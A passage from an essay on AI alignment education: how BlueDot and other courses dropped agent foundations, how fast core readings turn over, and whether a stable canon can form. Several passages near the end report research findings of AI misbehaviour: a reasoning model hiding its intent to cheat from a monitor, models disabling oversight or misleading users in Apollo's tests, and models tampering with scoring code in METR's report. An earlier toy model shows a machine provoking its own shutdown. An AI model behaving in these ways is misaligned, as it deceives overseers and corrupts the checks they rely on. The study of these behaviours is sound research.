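so the machine chooses the safe plan. Now suppose its designers set the value of being switched off at 6, which makes it indifferent between the gamble and the button. If the gamble goes badly, the machine can provoke someone into switching it off and get 6 instead of 2. The gamble is now worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

and the machine prefers it to the safe plan. The button has made it more reckless. A student can follow this in five minutes, and it is hard to see how they would learn it from experiments on a chatbot.

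There are also reasonable arguments for the removal. Ngo told his students in 2022 that people disagreed about how relevant agent foundations was to deep learning systems. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, a slow theoretical programme may produce results too late. Many beginners would get little from a week on AIXI, and those who want the theory can find it in more specialised courses such as the Iliad Intensive.

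All these reasons are about who should learn the subject and when, and none of them shows that the research is wrong. For comparison, Jones wrote in October 2024 that BlueDot was considering scrapping AI control because later sessions didn't build on it, there were few good resources, and people could easily pick it up afterwards. Control is now one of the five subjects BlueDot advertises. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models were on the same "not covered" list as agent foundations, but BlueDot's students now read about one such experiment.

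Control and misaligned models had an advantage, since researchers could keep publishing new experiments on them for teachers to assign. Agent foundations produces fewer experiments, so it may have more trouble returning to courses. Fleck thought that a handbook's selection of results also guides later research, and courses could have a similar effect. If most newcomers never hear of agent foundations, fewer of them will work on it, and teachers will have less new work on it to assign.

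## How fast do the teaching materials go out of date?

Agent foundations was one of many things BlueDot dropped from its course. Between late 2022 and 2024, the organisers removed most of the required readings or made them optional, and they have since replaced many of the newer ones. The problems have stayed on the course much longer than the readings about them.

### Measuring turnover

The retention rate is the share of a course's core readings that a later version of the same course still assigns as core:

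R = readings still core / readings originally core

If a course has 40 core readings and 10 of them are still core three years later, R is 0.25. To compare versions that are different lengths of time apart, we can convert R into a half-life, the time it would take to lose half the readings if the course always lost them at the same rate. With t years between the two versions, the half-life is

h = t × ln 2 / (−ln R)

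In the example, this gives 3 × 0.69/1.39 = 1.5 years. The 40 readings fall to 20 after 1.5 years and to 10 after 3 years.

A half-life is a rough summary of how much a course has changed, and it can be badly wrong over short periods. Radioactive atoms can decay at any moment, but course organisers usually change many readings at once, before a new run, and then leave most of them alone.

### What happened to the readings from 2022

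Ngo's late-2022 list now opens with a notice that it is obsolete because a new version started in February 2023. BlueDot Impact calls the 2023 version "the old curriculum" and tells people to use it only if they are already partway through. The March 2024 version had seven taught sessions, and an eighth followed in June. The current course has six units.

Smaller changes happen even faster. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) tells discussion leaders to wait until just before each session to copy its activities, because the organisers often improve them during the course.

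We can follow Ngo's readings through these versions with a count that works as follows:

- It starts from the 23 different core texts in Ngo's weeks on artificial general intelligence (AGI), goals, threat models, task decomposition and interpretability.
- For 2023, it uses the units that run from BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, on AGI, to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, on interpretability. It counts "Zoom In", a 2020 article on circuits in neural networks, as core that year because Reynolds lists it among the course materials.
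- For 2024, it uses the units on AI's near future, alignment, scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability.
- It leaves out RLHF, governance, agent foundations and careers.

| Version | Still core | Retention rate | Core or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 of 23 | 0.61 | At least 19 |
| 2024 | 4 of 23 | 0.17 | At least 14 |

The four readings that remained in 2024 were "Zoom In", two papers from 2018 that proposed iterated amplification and debate, and "Four Background Claims", a 2015 essay by Nate Soares on why AI might be dangerous. A reading that BlueDot moved to a unit outside the count would look like a loss, so the true retention rate may be a little higher.

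The 2022 and 2024 versions are about 18 months to two years apart, which gives a half-life of seven to ten months. These figures can be misleading over short periods. Only about three months passed between Ngo's last version and the February 2023 course, so the retention rate of 0.61 implies a half-life of about four months, but the next version didn't appear for another year.

At least 10 of the 19 readings that were no longer core in 2024 were on BlueDot's optional lists. If we count optional readings as well as core ones, the half-life of a reading on the course is between two and three years. Jones found that few students opened the optional resources, so whether a reading is core or optional matters for most students.

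### Readings that moved up and down

The table tracks some of the readings that moved. The last column covers two lessons in the current course, *Building AI safely is hard* and *How does AI think?*.

| Reading | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four Background Claims" (2015) | Core | Core | Core | Absent |
| "What failure looks like" (2019) | Core | Core | Optional | Optional |
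| "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" (2020) | Core | Core | Optional | Absent |
| "Zoom In" (2020) | Core | Core | Core | Not core |
| "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" (2021) | Optional | Core | Optional | Absent |
| "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021) | Optional | Unclear | Core | Core |

Ajeya Cotra's essay, the last in the table, became more important as the course changed. Ngo recommended it in 2022 as an accessible way to connect the ideas in the core readings. Reynolds lists it in the 2023 week on goal misgeneralisation without marking it optional, but it isn't on the page that BlueDot Impact keeps for that unit. He may have used an earlier version of the list or added the essay himself. The essay was core reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* by 2024 and is core in its *Unit 1* today.

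Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" was core reading in two units in 2023, including BlueDot Impact's Unit 2, on reward misspecification. A year later, it was no longer required reading on the course.

None of Ngo's 23 readings is core in either of the two current lessons, so the formula can't give a half-life, because ln 0 is undefined. The 22 core readings in the 2024 units give a better idea of recent turnover. At least four of them are core today: "What is AI alignment?", "Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?", "Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability" and Cotra's essay. If those were the only ones, the half-life over two years would be about ten months, much the same as before.

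BlueDot wrote three of the four itself, so it can update them whenever it likes and has less reason to replace them. Courses may also be starting to do what Kuhn said textbooks do, which is replace original works with shorter explanations for students. In 2022, the core readings on interpretability were all by the researchers who did the work. In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, which covered the same subject, had one introduction written for the course and used a blog post by Scott Alexander explaining a research paper in place of the paper itself. Today, none of the four core readings in the opening lesson of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* is a research paper.

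If turnover is part of how a canon forms, low retention could suggest that one is forming. It could also mean that BlueDot's students now have less technical background. One way to tell would be to check whether organisers who separately revise the same list keep the same works.

*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* seems to descend from Ngo's course, so it allows a small test of whether organisers are settling on the same classics. Its organisers kept five of the 23 readings as core, and BlueDot kept four in 2024. Only "Zoom In" and "AI safety via debate" are on both lists, and the Spring 2025 organisers link to a web summary of the debate paper. If both groups had chosen their readings at random, they would have agreed on at least two about one time in five, so the overlap is little evidence that organisers are converging.

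Old versions also stay in use. In autumn 2025, the Toronto group TAISI was teaching a near-copy of BlueDot's eight-week alignment course, although BlueDot had already announced a new range of courses. BlueDot's course therefore changes faster than what students in general read.

### Why the organisers changed their courses

BlueDot Impact redesigned its courses in 2025 because it judged that AI progress was not going to slow down, which it says became clear with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024. Its staff decided that the courses weren't comprehensive enough and interviewed more than 50 experts. They did not claim to have found mistakes in the old readings.

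They asked how soon AI might become dangerous, how costly it would be to control, how quickly its abilities would reach bad actors, whether it would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts did not agree on a strategy. The suggestions ranged from having governments control how companies train and deploy AI to letting many groups train it while making society better able to cope with the results.

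BlueDot made room for all of these views by arranging its courses around five layers of defence:

- Prevent people from training dangerous models, for example through treaties.
- Detect what models can do.
- Constrain models that have dangerous abilities.
- Help society withstand attacks that use AI.
- Adapt to a world with AGI.

Someone who wants strict limits on training and someone who trusts cybersecurity more can both teach from this list. BlueDot says the debate should be about how thick each layer needs to be. The list reflects agreement about which topics to cover, but it leaves the experts' main disagreements unresolved.

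The redesign also changed who the courses are for. BlueDot wants to train "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers", and its intended students include treaty negotiators, economists and biosecurity experts. It put technical safety in a separate course for machine-learning engineers. BlueDot may have dropped some readings because they didn't suit the new students. Adam Shapiro made the same point about school textbooks.

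ARENA has changed more by adding and removing whole subjects. Its second run, in 2023, covered training at scale, which includes splitting the training of a large model among many chips. Evaluations of language models later replaced that material and have their own week in the ninth run. The exercises on transformers, interpretability and reinforcement learning stayed, and students on both runs could look for induction heads. Exercises may last longer than readings, because an engineer can keep a working exercise and update the code around it.

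The Center for AI Safety offers an abridged and updated version of Hendrycks's textbook online, while the printed edition remains unchanged. Grey and colleagues continuously revise their textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. Revision keeps a book current, but students who read it several months apart may learn different things, and a canon depends partly on people being able to assume that others have learned the same things.

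### How old are the works in other textbooks?

In "The Hierarchy of the Sciences?" (1983), the sociologist Stephen Cole compared the works cited in introductory physics, chemistry and sociology textbooks. The physics and chemistry textbooks mostly discussed old work, much of it from before 1900. The sociology textbooks cited far more works, most of them from the previous couple of decades.

Cole thought that researchers at the frontier of physics disagree about new work roughly as much as sociologists do, and that most new papers in either field are soon forgotten. Physics differs from sociology in having a core of older knowledge that nearly all physicists accept and every student learns. On this view, fast turnover in research is normal, and the test of a settled core is whether some of the results stay in the textbooks.

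The 36 core readings in Ngo's 2022 course were much newer than even Cole's sociology references. Their median year of publication was 2020, and ten came out in 2022. Only five were from before 2017, and the oldest was a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion.

The comparison is unfair in some ways. An alignment course in 2022 could not have assigned a century of research, because hardly anyone worked on the subject before 2000. Cole also looked at textbooks, while Ngo compiled a reading list, which has no reason to cite Newton just because it uses one of his ideas. A fairer comparison would date the ideas instead of the publications. Norbert Wiener warned about badly chosen purposes in 1960, so a course that assigns a 2025 article on reward hacking is teaching a much older idea.

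Even so, a teacher in 2022 had about twenty years of writing on alignment to choose from and mostly used work from the last two or three. Unlike physics students, who mostly learn what physicists have relied on for generations, newcomers to alignment have to learn a lot that specialists have known for only a few months.

### When is a new reading a new problem?

Some of the replacements hardly matter, though each one lowers the retention rate. Ngo taught goal misgeneralisation from a paper by Langosco and colleagues, and BlueDot switched in 2023 to one by Shah and colleagues on the same problem. Ngo also assigned Holden Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, and BlueDot replaced it with Scott Alexander's summary of the same estimate.

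Exercises that depend on a particular model go out of date faster than exercises about concepts. In 2022, Ngo suggested asking OpenAI's model how it would achieve some large goal, then how it would do each step, until the answers stopped making sense. The results would have changed with every new model. Another of his exercises is to explain why it would be wrong to describe the agents in DeepMind's article on specification gaming as cases of goal misgeneralisation. The answer, that the agents were doing what the reward encouraged, stays the same when new models are released.

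BlueDot's March 2024 session on AI safety had an exercise that teachers should be able to reuse for years with new cases. Students explained a case to each other from memory, including what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether outer or inner alignment had failed. In the previous session, students had 24 hours to respond to a fictional company that was about to release human-level AI built on OpenAI's "mysterious Q* project". Q* was a rumour at the time and means little to most students now, but a teacher could change the name and keep the rest of the exercise.

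In other cases the problem itself changed. Ngo's week on interpretability began with pictures of what single neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. In 2023 BlueDot made these optional and added "Toy Models of Superposition" to the core. In superposition, a network stores more features (things it can recognise) than it has neurons.

With two neurons, for example, a network can represent three features as arrows pointing 120 degrees apart. The drawback is that the arrows overlap. When one feature is present with strength 1, each of the other two gets a reading of

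cos 120° = −0.5

The network can ignore negative readings, so sharing neurons between features does no harm as long as the features rarely occur together. But a picture of what excites one of these neurons may show a confusing mixture of features. Researchers could no longer just ask what a neuron detects and had to work out how to separate the features first. A student who knew only the older method could not apply it directly to the new case.

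We can count subjects to compare how fast the problems change with how fast the readings do. Ngo's outline had nine subjects: AGI, goals and misalignment, threat models, learning from humans, task decomposition, interpretability, agent foundations, governance, and careers. Five or six have a clear counterpart in the current *Technical AI Safety* course, depending on whether we count its readings on threats. This gives the subjects a half-life of roughly five to seven years, compared with less than a year for the core readings. The figure is very approximate, because a broad heading can survive while everything under it changes, and a subject missing from this course may be taught elsewhere, as governance is in a course of its own.

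The current course also covers subjects that Ngo's didn't teach separately, mainly evaluations and AI control. Both were much smaller subjects in 2022, partly because the models could do less.

### Can a stable canon form?

The best argument for a stable canon is that some questions have outlasted the systems they were first asked about. In one of Ngo's 2022 exercises, students had to design an experiment to test whether a network trained not to have a certain kind of thought might keep having it in a form that researchers can't detect. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a very similar experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. They penalised a reasoning model when it wrote down an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but often stopped mentioning it in its written reasoning.

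A student who had done the exercise three years earlier would have understood at once why the result was worrying. The question helped with a kind of model that didn't exist when Ngo wrote it, which is what Kuhn expected from a good exemplar.

Computer security has principles that last, although its students also have to deal with systems that keep changing. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The machines he had in mind are obsolete, but teachers still use the principle, and students can apply it to new software. An alignment canon could consist of principles like this, taught with new cases every year.

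The main argument against a settled canon is that AI systems change within months, which makes some of what teachers say about them false. In notes from 2022, Ngo told students that deliberate deception was probably beyond the agents of the time. Two years later, Apollo Research published "Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming", which MAIA now recommends. In some of its tests, models instructed to pursue a goal tried to switch off oversight or misled the people they worked for. The facts can change even during a single run of a course. Reynolds's materials for the course that began in February 2023 include two papers that came out that March, one of them on GPT-4.

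An alignment researcher can show that a method works on one model and then find that it fails on the next. Chemistry teachers don't have this difficulty, because a correct measurement of the proportions of copper and oxygen in copper oxide stayed correct after chemists accepted Dalton's theory. Security teachers do have it with particular defences, but they also have many cases in which a defence held up against determined attackers for years. Kerckhoffs's principle, for example, would be much less useful without ciphers that work. Alignment teachers have few comparable successes on very capable systems.

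Ngo described this gap in 2022. Methods like RLHF had worked on existing problems, but there were better theoretical reasons to expect methods based on breaking up tasks to work on much more capable systems. He regretted that no technique had both advantages. Later courses have added better experiments on oversight, such as weak-to-strong generalisation, but a teacher could still give much the same warning today. A problem can stay on a syllabus because researchers agree that it is fundamental, or because nobody has solved it.

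A canon of problems looks more achievable than a canon of solutions, but the problems may also change while their names stay the same. The 2020 article on specification gaming describes researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A better reward would fix that particular mistake.

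BlueDot's students now read "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking", a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Some models got high scores by tampering with the code that timed or marked their work. When the researchers described this behaviour to o3 and asked whether the user would have wanted it, o3 answered no. This case and the robot arm fit the same definition, and a teacher could reasonably put them in the same lesson. But the robot arm could not recognise that anyone wanted a stack, whereas o3 could apparently recognise what people wanted and still did something else. A student who had learned only to write clearer rewards would not have learned how to deal with o3's behaviour.
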